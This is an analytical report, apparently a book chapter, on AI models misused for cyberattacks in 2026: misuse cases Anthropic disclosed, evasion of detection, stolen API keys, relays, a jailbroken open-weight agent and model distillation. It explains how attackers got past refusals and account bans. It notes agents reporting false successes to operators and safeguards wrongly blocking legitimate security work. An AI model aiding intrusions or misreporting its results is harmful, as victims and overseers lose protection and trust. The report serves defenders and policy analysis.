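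That figure applies to one known technique, and the company had the chance to train against it. Repeated attempts could also get past the safeguard, as they did with Claude's refusals in the Mexican breach. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success, although account monitoring might well detect that many attempts. No provider can easily measure how many real attacks it misses, since it can only count the ones it eventually discovers.

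The most quoted figure on wrongly blocked requests is that Fable 5 hands over to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News notes that this figure includes correctly blocked requests, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security. If 5% of sessions concerned security, the safeguards could interrupt all of them and the overall rate would still be 5%.

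### What wrong refusals cost defenders

This may explain why practitioners report a much worse experience. A security specialist quoted by SecurityBrief took the 5% to be a false-positive rate and said that legitimate prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often in their tests. Ordinary terms, such as the standard name for a catalogued software flaw, were often enough to trigger them. Anthropic's figure and the specialist's complaint can both be accurate, because security teams send far more of the requests that the classifiers look for. The specialist gave no count, so the rate for defenders remains unclear.

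Users had made similar complaints about Opus 4.7. SC Media reports that they saw its safeguards flag ordinary programming conversations and cybersecurity teaching material as high-risk. Because these complaints come only from people annoyed enough to write, they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help with malware analysis, so a block there is a mistake that better classifiers could fix. Safeguards against other dangers may also cause such blocks. TechLetters' *Anthropic access cut by Washington* describes malware that AI tools could decline to analyse because the file contained words associated with weapons design. Loosening the cyber rules wouldn't help in such a case. Anthropic chose to block authorised testing in Fable 5, however, so a more accurate classifier would block it more consistently.

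Some researchers think that defenders need more than fewer mistakes. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders should build agents that can attack, and use them on their own systems first. Their reasoning is economic. An attack on many targets pays when

p · v > c,

where p is the chance of success against each target, v the profit from a success and c the cost of an attempt. Suppose a success is worth $10,000. If each attempt costs $1,000, the attacker has to succeed more than 10% of the time. At $1 an attempt, one success in 10,000 covers the costs. Small organisations that were never worth a skilled intruder's time then become worth attacking, and Zhuo and colleagues doubt that human testers could check them all.

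They also argue that safeguards can't prevent this, because attackers can remove them from an open-weight model or train a model of their own. That argument is strong, but their claim that attackers easily bypass existing safeguards looks too broad after FAR.AI's July results, at least for the best-protected models that companies host themselves.

Zhuo and colleagues oppose putting attack agents on general sale. They propose better tests covering every stage of an attack, agents trained to find flaws in real software, and rules that confine those agents to audited practice networks. Developers would then use what the agents learn to train defense-only agents. The plan would reduce the risk of misuse, but it would do little for a testing firm that must work on a client's actual network. Someone would also have to decide who may run the practice networks, which brings back the problem of telling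 defenders from attackers.

Anthropic accepts much of the defenders' complaint. In its launch post for Fable 5, it acknowledged that the safeguards would frustrate some users and promised to reduce wrong refusals. It defended its caution by arguing that answers to the same questions professionals ask could give attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere. It also agrees that finding and reporting flaws helps defenders more than attackers, but it initially blocked Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss.

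Anthropic later changed which cyber tasks it blocks. It lets all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, but it widened the safety margin because the new model is better at cyber tasks. It expects to keep blocking some harmless requests. Professionals whose work is still blocked can apply for verified access, though Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still stop work it has approved.

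## State, criminal and activist operations disclosed in September 2026

In the ten months after Anthropic exposed GTG-1002, attackers with very different aims used Claude in similar ways. The cyber chapter of Anthropic's 10 September 2026 report on seven areas of misuse describes several of these attackers, whose operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of these operations used the deployed Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity of this kind on the stronger Fable or Mythos.

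Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. It still draws broad conclusions from them, including that AI has shifted the burden of detection onto defenders and that an attacker's skill no longer shows whether a state is behind the attack. Four of the cases have enough detail to test those conclusions.

### Four attackers using the same product

| Attacker | Targets | Work done by people | Work done by Claude | Damage according to Anthropic |
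|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly governments, militaries, embassies and drone companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Choosing targets; refining the automated system | Research, deceptive emails, parts of live intrusions, sorting stolen data, rebuilding detected malware | Mail from at least eight organisations; software for a drone's vision system; over 300,000 identity records |
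| GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group | About 50 organisations in seven industries and several governments | Building the system; reading its results; some work inside networks | Looking for new flaws, writing exploits, scanning networks, collecting public documents | Student data from an education company; access to a retailer's live systems; citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters | Software providers and their customers, an airline, an energy company and others | Setting general goals; extortion and sales | Exploring networks, writing and running scripts, copying data | Over a terabyte from one technology provider; access to tens of millions of passenger records |
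| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist | 42 European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organisations | Choosing targets; directing the campaign | Developing an exploit, running sub-agents, helping to build a search service for personal data | Access inside at least 14 targets; 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases |

The target counts measure different things. Anthropic counted the Russian group's targets from its plans and reconnaissance as well as its live attacks, so the group may have scouted some of them without attacking. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, nevertheless writes that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. The activist got into a third of the targets Anthropic tracked, while Anthropic describes only three successes among GTG-10007's 50 or so. A small party's website is probably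 easier to break into than a government network, so this difference doesn't show that the activist was the better hacker.

GTG-20006 mostly sought intelligence about Ukraine, particularly about drones. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts, then spent several days reverse-engineering stolen vision software, which revealed the product's design, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. The group also targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. To reach people while they travelled, it broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used stolen guest information to identify people of interest. It also stole identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a North African government authority.

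It is less clear whom GTG-10007 worked for. Anthropic calls the case espionage. The group scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, and its 13 agents collected public military and government material on a schedule. But Anthropic doesn't directly attribute the group to the Chinese government, and it says the operators worked hands-on only against victims inside China. That would be odd for a foreign intelligence operation. It also seems inconsistent with the theft of the Southeast Asian citizens' records, unless the automated part of the system took them.

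ShinyHunters is a collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to publish it. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several clusters of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, although The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) applies it to a single French-speaking operator. That operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access codes developers had left inside.

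Another affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of the provider's customers. The stolen data included more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let their holder act as a signed-in user. Copying the tokens from more than 40 companies took about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. In a different intrusion, an attacker used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they were extorting.

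The activist stole much less data, but some of it was unusually sensitive. About 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform included people's political opinions, and other files held student applications from minors. The activist combined the stolen material with tens of millions of rows from older leaks, some with health identifiers or information from justice systems. The combined data was used to build anonymous websites where anyone could look up people linked to one political movement by name. Those people can't make their politics private again, whereas a company can cancel a stolen login token.

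The criminals and the activist let their agents run for hours or days with little supervision, while a person in the Russian group made each targeting decision. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because several of the most serious break-ins came from operations where a person directed every step. The warning is useful, and it also helps that Anthropic does not give a single percentage like the disputed one for GTG-1002. But Anthropic says little about what Claude refused in these cases or how the attackers got past its refusals, so readers learn more about what the attackers did with the model than about which safeguard failed.

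### What others saw of the hotel attacks

The best outside evidence concerns the hotel attacks, which the security firm ReliaQuest described on 23 July. Four days later, Thailand's national computer emergency team published a notice, ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), which reported affected venues in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia. The notice relays what security researchers had disclosed, so it adds little independent evidence.

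Microsoft (2026) published a much fuller investigation on 31 July, six weeks before Anthropic's report. It traced the hotel attacks back to early May, whereas ThaiCERT's notice dates them from June. Microsoft had not established how the attackers first got in, but it noticed that many of the affected networks used similar equipment and management systems, and it suspected that the attackers had reached a service the venues shared. Anthropic, looking from the attackers' side, reports break-ins at companies that provide such services. The two accounts also describe similar malware, including programs that stop a victim's security software from receiving updates.

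Microsoft says the attackers used AI to support "a significant portion" of the operations. It saw them revise their main malware rapidly. It also thought an AI model might have helped write another program, which contained full developer comments, including some that explained how the code avoided Microsoft's own detection. This evidence comes from the malware, not from Anthropic's records of conversations. However, Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so it may have learned some of what it says about AI from them.

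Microsoft identifies the attackers as a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. Anthropic says more cautiously that its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard. According to CPO Magazine, ReliaQuest had connected a similar campaign to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. Microsoft thinks the two groups use similar methods but work separately.

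Anthropic is the only source for the thefts from drone companies and the North African authority, and for everything in the other three cases. Otto and The Hacker News retell those cases without adding evidence from victims. The victims could check parts of them, and so could the developers of WordPress, the website software in which the activist reportedly found a new flaw.

Anthropic published indicators of compromise with these cases, which it had declined to do for GTG-1002, so other organisations can now do some checking too. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, counts the indicators and the depth of the case studies as advantages over OpenAI's reports. As with GTG-1002, such indicators can help to identify the attacker but not how much of the work Claude did.

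### The cost of detection

When a security company learns to recognise a piece of malware, every customer who receives the update is protected from it. Attackers used to need skilled people and time to write a replacement. Anthropic argues that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", because GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its tools and to rebuild any that were recognised.

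The argument is about two lengths of time. Let D be the time that defenders need to recognise a new tool, and R the time that the attacker needs to replace it once they have. If the attacker uses one tool at a time, the share of time in which it has a working tool is

D / (D + R).

If the attacker takes ten days to replace a detected tool (R) and the defenders take ten days to recognise each new version (D), the attacker has a working tool half the time. If an agent cuts R to an hour and D stays at ten days, the share rises to 99.6%. The defenders would also have to cut D to an hour to bring it back to half. They also have more work to do, since they have to find a sample, analyse it and send an update to every customer, while the attacker can use a model to make a replacement.

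Anthropic says that attackers can outpace detection "at least in theory". The qualification is needed because the result depends on D staying the same when the attacker rebuilds the tool, which is true of only some kinds of detection. The simplest kind compares a file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its exact contents, with a list of known bad files. Even a trivial rebuild changes the fingerprint and evades this check. Detection that looks for similar code or suspicious behaviour can recognise a rebuilt tool the first time it appears. When it does, D is close to zero, and quickly replacing the tool helps the attacker very little.

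ReversingLabs, a malware analysis company, had some of the group's malware in its collection and says it had classified those samples weeks before Anthropic's report. It received five builds of one program in 25 days, each with a different fingerprint, but a comparison of their code found only two variants. Defenders who compared code would therefore have had to start again only twice, instead of five times if they relied on fingerprints.

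ReversingLabs says this pattern matches Anthropic's description but doesn't establish whether AI produced the builds. A new build appeared about every five or six days, much slower than the extreme case in the formula, although the company would have missed any builds that never reached it. Since ReversingLabs recognised the malware, the agents' checks evidently did not cover every way of detecting it. The company benefits from this conclusion because it sells the kind of analysis that detected the malware.

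State groups could already replace their tools quickly before this case. Shields (2025), writing for Google's threat intelligence team, reports that the Russian state group COLDRIVER was using new malware five days after a public report exposed its old malware in May 2025. Google never saw the old malware again. Shields doesn't know how long the group had been developing the replacement, and a group that keeps a spare ready can switch quickly without AI. An agent may therefore matter less for the first replacement than for the fifth or tenth, when a human team would have run out of spares.

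Attackers with access to AI don't always replace their tools quickly either. WithSecure, a Finnish security company, has followed a Russian-speaking group it calls GREYVIBE, which has attacked Ukrainian targets since at least August 2025 and appears to use AI in most stages of its work. The group disguised its malware with several tools, including one program that WithSecure thinks the group wrote itself. That program was in use from October 2025 and still turned up about half a year later, in March or April 2026, though perhaps nobody had forced the group to replace it.

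Even with a new malware file, GTG-20006 still had to sign in to victims' mailboxes and copy what was there. Microsoft says the group's method of tricking people into granting that access was not fundamentally new. A company that watches for unusual sign-ins can catch this activity whichever version of the malware the group used. The claim about costs is convincing for detection that recognises particular files, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish it for detection based on behaviour.

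### Does skill still distinguish states from individuals?

Anthropic says that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between states and individuals, and that an operation's sophistication has therefore "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind it.

The cases are fairly good evidence that AI replaced labour. One activist got inside 14 organisations, wrote custom software and processed tens of millions of records, which would ordinarily have needed several people. The evidence that AI replaced skill is weaker, because Anthropic doesn't establish what these attackers could do without Claude. The activist built a custom scanning program and may already have been a good programmer. Anthropic says only that two of GTG-10007's operators were students of computing and communications. One of them had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations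 at another. Otto's summary goes further and says two Chinese undergraduates ran the group, which makes them sound like amateurs. The activist and the students look like capable people who used Claude to get much more done. Anthropic likewise concluded from the 832 banned accounts that orchestration, not technical skill, separated high-risk users from low-risk ones.

The choice of cases also favours the claim, because a company that publishes its most striking examples will include the individuals who did best with AI and leave out those who failed. The examples show that one person can now run a campaign of this size, but readers can't tell from them how many people can.

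Sophistication can lose much of its value as a clue even if the gap has only narrowed. An investigator who sees a sophisticated attack should multiply the odds that a state was behind it by

P(sophisticated | state) / P(sophisticated | not a state).

Suppose that 80% of state operations look sophisticated and only 10% of other operations do. Seeing a sophisticated attack then multiplies the odds that a state is responsible by eight. If AI raises the share for other operations to 60%, the same observation raises those odds by only a third. The numbers are invented, but sophistication becomes nearly useless as evidence of a state attacker well before individuals match states' capabilities.

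GREYVIBE seems to serve a state's interests without being very skilled, which makes skill a weaker clue to state backing. Its targets include Ukrainian soldiers and officials, its operators keep Moscow working hours, and WithSecure has high confidence that its work suits Russian interests. Yet WithSecure rates the group's sophistication as only low to moderate and thinks it may include current or former criminals. Some of its malware also appears in seemingly unrelated criminal campaigns, and it installed cryptocurrency-mining software on a few victims' machines. WithSecure can't tell whether the group belongs to a Russian agency, takes orders from one or combines state personnel with criminals.

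WithSecure found signs that GREYVIBE used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and an image generator to make lures, write malware and produce commands to run on victims' machines. The group still showed a lack of skill. One of its custom programs, probably written with a model's help, had design flaws that let WithSecure watch part of the operation for a long time. The group also uploaded its test files to public malware-scanning services, where researchers could find them. With AI, the group produced more software than it could have otherwise, but nobody in it seems to have caught the mistakes.

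According to Cybersecurity Help's *Suspected Russian hackers linked to CANFAIL malware targeting Ukrainian orgs*, Google also thinks another suspected Russian group, probably affiliated with Russian intelligence, has less skill and fewer resources than other Russian attackers and uses language models to compensate. Google and WithSecure both still ranked these groups below others after the groups had adopted AI, so investigators can still see differences in skill.

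The Record's *Russian military hackers revive advanced malware to spy on Ukraine, researchers say* reports findings by the security company ESET that APT28's advanced development team has been active again since April 2024, with two main spying programs that it often uses together. A state presumably keeps such a team because it can do things that a less skilled group with a chatbot can't. But the team returned before AI agents could do much of this work, so its return is only modest evidence about 2026.

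Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) notes that many attackers now rent malware or share tools, which makes it harder to tell who is behind an intrusion. WithSecure expects AI to add to the problem, because a group that keeps generating new code leaves fewer links to its past work.

Investigators still have clues that don't depend on how advanced the malware is. Microsoft connected the hotel attacks to Midnight Blizzard through technical overlaps with an earlier sub-group, how the attackers took email and approached victims over messaging apps, and whom they targeted. Carelessness can also provide clues. The ShinyHunters affiliate with the 1.8 million apps exposed one of his own servers and several access codes, and Anthropic published three aliases for him. Anthropic now considers intent the main difference between states and criminals. That seems right for a group that spends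 days studying the suppliers of a drone camera, but intent is harder to infer when a state group steals something that criminals also want, such as 300,000 identity records.

### Old techniques and new flaws

Anthropic writes that none of the operations depended on "some entirely novel technique that defenders have never seen". In the same chapter, it reports that the activist gained administrator accounts on at least four victims' websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress. It also reports that GTG-10007 found several unknown flaws in a major security product, and that one of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network devices in one month.

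The two statements are compatible if "technique" means a general method, because breaking into a public website through a flaw in its software is an old method even when the flaw is new.

A website owner can close a known flaw by installing an update, but if only the attacker knows about the flaw, there is no update to install and the owner has to rely on noticing the intruder afterwards. By Anthropic's own account, ordinary maintenance would not have protected those four websites, though Anthropic's sentence could leave readers thinking it would have stopped all of these attacks.

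The operations depended on new flaws to different degrees. The activist used the WordPress flaw against at least four of the 14 or more organisations and had other ways into the rest, so the campaign would have been smaller without it but would still have happened. GTG-10007 confirmed the security product's flaws in its own test environment. It also attacked several governments' devices of the kinds it had developed exploits for, but Anthropic doesn't say that any of those attempts succeeded. Some of the group's break-ins used weak or stolen passwords.

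The figure of more than a dozen counts possible flaws, some of which may not be real. Claude had reported false successes to GTG-1002's operators, and a model that searches code for flaws can report ones that don't exist. GTG-10007 told its agents to supply evidence and tested exploits on copies of the products, which should have removed many false findings. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the flaws passed these checks or name the products, so outsiders can't work out the number themselves.

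The more important change may be in the supply of working exploits for unknown flaws. These used to be scarce because finding a flaw took an expert weeks or months, so attackers had reason to save them for valuable targets. Someone who can produce them easily can use one on a small political website. Anthropic similarly says that the attacks are familiar but their economics have changed.

### The missing totals

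Martin writes that security experts largely applauded the report but that it "doesn't share broader figures" on how much misuse Anthropic detects. This limits what anyone can conclude from the cases. For example, Anthropic says that the way GTG-1002 worked has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. If it published only the most remarkable of thousands of operations, they would probably include a state, a criminal and an activist working this way, even if such operations were still very rare.

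It would help to know how many accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse each month, how many of those used agents inside a victim's network, and how long they were active before the ban. The June study of banned accounts provides only part of this information. Maier (2026), in *AI in the Crosshairs*, also sees limits to what people can learn from a company's investigation of its own product.

Even complete figures from Anthropic would cover only Claude, but attackers may use several models in one operation, as OpenAI observed again in February 2026. GREYVIBE apparently used at least three AI services, and the activist compared findings from several models.

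Asking for more disclosure could backfire if it makes companies regret what they already disclose. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's team for disrupting such threats and now works on security at Google, expected some coverage to blame Claude without mentioning that the public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated them. He warned that companies will stop sharing such findings if nobody gives them an incentive or requires them to. An incentive might well produce more case studies like these four, which show a company catching attackers. Monthly totals could also show how much misuse went on before anyone noticed, so a company is less likely to publish them unless a rule requires it.

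## Stolen access, resellers and open-weight models

When Anthropic catches someone using Claude for an attack, it bans the account. The attacker may still be able to use somebody else's API key, buy access from an unauthorised reseller, or run an open-weight model that needs no account.

### Stolen API keys

An API key is a secret code that lets software use a model through the key owner's account. Anyone who copies the code can use the account too. According to Anthropic, an attacker who steals a key can sell it, use computing that the owner pays for, and make an attack appear to come from the owner.

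The French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist wrote a program that searched public software packages for keys developers had left inside, checked which ones worked and switched between them. Switching spread the activist's requests across the normal traffic of several owners. If an attacker sends 5,000 requests a day through one key whose owner sends 100,000, the owner's traffic rises by 5%. Spreading those requests evenly across ten such keys raises each owner's traffic by 0.5%, which is hard to notice from volume alone.

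The false identity may be worth more to an attacker than the free computing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the cost of one long attack on a simulated company network at about $85 with Claude Opus. At that price, one attempt on each of the activist's 42 targets would cost about $3,600, which many criminals could afford.

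When an attacker uses a stolen key, the model can still refuse requests and the classifiers still check each one. Safeguards that depend on knowing the customer fail, because the provider sees an established business with a payment history. If the provider closes the account, it cuts off the victim, and the attacker moves to another key.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective, stole keys to AI services during several intrusions. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over its keys for several providers. The attacker's software then switched to the stolen keys while it continued to attack the same company, which therefore paid for part of the attack. GTG-50020 also tried and failed to access an unreleased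 Claude model.

How much it helps to cancel a key depends on how easily the attacker can find another. If an attacker finds usable keys at random times, on average λ per day, and each works for L days on average, the chance of having no working key at a given moment is

e^(−λL).

In an invented example, an attacker who finds one key a day on average, each of which works for a week, is without a key less than 0.1% of the time. If owners and providers cancelled each key after a day, the attacker would be without one 37% of the time. Cancelling keys quickly therefore matters, but it isn't enough while new ones are easy to find.

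Customers can lower λ by keeping keys out of public code, apps and websites, where attackers constantly look for them. Anthropic advises customers to protect AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their live systems. Setting a spending limit and checking for use that no employee can explain should also shorten L.

Even a careful customer can lose a key through someone else's software. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that in March 2026 a criminal group hid a password-stealing program in a widely used tool that connects software to several AI providers. Google thinks this could have exposed many AI keys. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) suggests that automation may also speed up the supply of stolen keys, although the credentials it describes were not specifically AI keys.

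Some malware is designed to keep working after it loses an API key. Google describes an Android spying program that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen to get instructions on where to tap. Its operators can send it a new Gemini key remotely, so cancelling the old one might interrupt it only briefly. Google says it disabled the accounts and other assets linked to the program.

Anthropic says that all the stolen keys came from its customers' systems and that the attackers never broke into its own. The company can cancel a key once it knows about the theft, but it can't secure every customer's computers.

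### Resellers and anonymous access

Many stolen keys end up with unauthorised resellers. Anthropic describes brokers who supply reseller networks with keys and login sessions, which the networks replace as they run out. Buyers don't need an Anthropic account, so a ban closes the account of the reseller or of the person whose key the reseller was using.

Some resellers also cheat their customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

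In a similar scheme, attackers set up websites that posed as discount AI services and offered malicious programs disguised as popular AI tools. The programs sent the attackers every password and login session on the victim's device and kept sending new ones, so a victim who only changed a password would have the new one stolen too.

Google has seen state-linked groups seek anonymous access on a large scale. One group linked to China tried to use a public script advertised as a way to automatically register premium AI accounts, get past bot checks and cancel the subscriptions immediately. Another, which mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, used relay software that combines accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Such relays make account monitoring less informative because they spread one person's requests over many accounts, as GTG-1002 did, and mix them with other people's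 requests.

Google suggests that providers look for network traces of the relay services. Anthropic asks some users to prove their identity, and it tries to link suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban the accounts together. But after it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

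A model provider can still read requests sent through a relay, even though the relay hides who sent them. Unit 42 investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who had set up access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models this way. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. Only OpenAI can check these claims, but they fit the general pattern that content safeguards still work when the provider doesn't know who the customer is.

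Customers can protect themselves by buying only through authorised channels. That advice won't deter someone who uses a reseller because the provider doesn't serve their country or has already banned them.

### A two-week attack on a European telecom

Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them on a private machine, without the maker's permission or a false identity. UK AISI notes that the maker then permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Classifiers on the maker's servers don't protect a private copy, and someone with the files can often reverse the training that makes the model refuse.

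On 8 November 2026, the security firm Malbear Labs published findings on an agent that had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations hosted on its systems. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agent ran on a version of DeepSeek with a jailbreak of about 78,000 characters. The transcripts contain no refusals. The operator wrote short messages in Chinese, choosing which part of the network to attack and placing three machines off limits, but mostly left the agent to work and checked on it occasionally.

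The agent got in through a flaw in the company's telephone software that the maker fixed in August. It then used two much older flaws, one catalogued in 2013, to reach other machines. According to Malbear, the transcripts show it extracting dozens of sets of login details, private encryption keys and a healthcare organisation's user directory.

The evidence for the largest losses is weaker. The agent reported that it had reached subscribers' billing records and, through a database that still had its default password, millions of patient records. Malbear's post doesn't say whether any victim confirmed this, how much data left the network, or whether the agent got into all 13 organisations. The agent may have overstated its success, as Claude did to GTG-1002's operators.

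The victim's security software blocked one exploit, and the agent changed its approach without being told to. When the software blocked a program for carrying traffic through the network, the agent wrote a replacement. Malbear also lists more than a dozen other flaws that the agent found, targeted or kept ready, and marks none of them as successfully exploited.

Malbear found the campaign during a routine search for exposed folders on the internet. The attacker had left open the agent's working folder, which contained more than 70 transcripts and reports the agent had written. Malbear thinks the operator was probably of Chinese origin but doesn't link the attack to a government.

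Mascellino doesn't say whether the attacker ran DeepSeek privately or used a hosted service. The difference matters because an open-weight model is beyond its maker's control only when someone else runs it. The attacker in Unit 42's case used DeepSeek's own API, so DeepSeek could in principle have seen the requests and closed the account, but Unit 42 doesn't report that it did.

That attacker's agent was much less successful than the one in the telecom case. It searched for vulnerable systems, gave up on one product and chose another by itself, but all its intrusion attempts failed because the targets lacked the settings the exploits needed. Unit 42 stresses how narrowly the agent failed, but the campaign's only successful attacks were manual ones, in which the same person stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The agent then exposed its operator by sharing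 the wrong folder on the internet, which let Unit 42 read its records.

Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports an estimate by the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. TeamT5 says DeepSeek's models are popular with Chinese hackers, but it can't always tell which model a group used. The groups may have had other reasons to attack more often.

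### How far open-weight models trail

UK AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short cyber tasks. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute estimates that the overall gap is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

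Estimates of how far a model lags behind the best models can differ when they cover more than cyber tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability. UK AISI found it five months behind on its short cyber tasks, but further behind on the simulated network.

In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. In 41 tasks that required exploits for a browser component, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the successful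 attempt doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

The institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards were on and didn't stop it. An attacker using the public version of a closed model also has to get past its safeguards, so the closed models' practical advantage is smaller than the gap in ability suggests.

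Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of finding known flaws. A single test can overstate a model's ability, however. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the testing company Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

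*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. If Barry counts back from GLM-5.3's release, that means early 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic go further in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, writing that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, but Barry's estimate suggests that it succeeds less often.

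Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that an attempt on the simulated network cost $85 with Opus, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The lower price helps most with simple attacks on many targets.

### Copying closed models through their answers

Distillation trains one model on another's answers. Companies often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can collect answers from a closed model without permission. Anthropic says, since its first disclosure in February 2026, seven Chinese AI companies have done this to Claude. The table gives Anthropic's figures for five of them. The daily averages assume that "May to July" means all three months.

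| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

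Moonshot's campaign was larger than DeepSeek's in total, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. All the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies. The companies and the services that relayed the requests could check the figures against their own records, but they have little reason to publish the results.

The companies got access through the same relays, fake accounts and stolen keys that attackers use. Of the other two companies in Anthropic's count, SenseTime bought recorded conversations from outside suppliers, and MiniMax ran its own relay service through a shell company. A provider that closes a relay still can't recover conversations that have already been recorded and sold.

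According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. One such customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic was serving people it would never have accepted as customers, who presumably didn't know they were using Claude. This also complicates investigations, because a record of requests to DeepSeek's service doesn't prove that a DeepSeek model answered them.

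Zhipu's campaign is the most relevant to intrusion. Before it released GLM-5.3, its researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice problems and collected solutions from another American company's best model. They mainly used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. They had first tried Fable 5, but gave up after its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says they chose the other models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The safeguards built to stop attackers also made Fable 5 harder to copy, but a copier, like a jailbreaker, could switch to a less protected model.

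It is unclear how much GLM-5.3 gained from this. Axios reports that Z.ai also trained the model by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments; Anthropic doesn't separate the two effects. Lebovic (2026) disputes an April White House memorandum's claim that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, he argues that this is no longer always true, citing the cyber abilities of GLM-5.1, an earlier model in the series. If he is right, governments shouldn't assume that distilled models will remain weaker than the originals.

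Anthropic has responded by using classifiers to look for copying, showing users a summary of Claude's reasoning that is less useful for training than the full reasoning, and making it harder to manipulate a conversation so that Claude reveals its reasoning. These measures may slow the next campaign, but they can't remove what a released model has already learned.

### What remains possible after release

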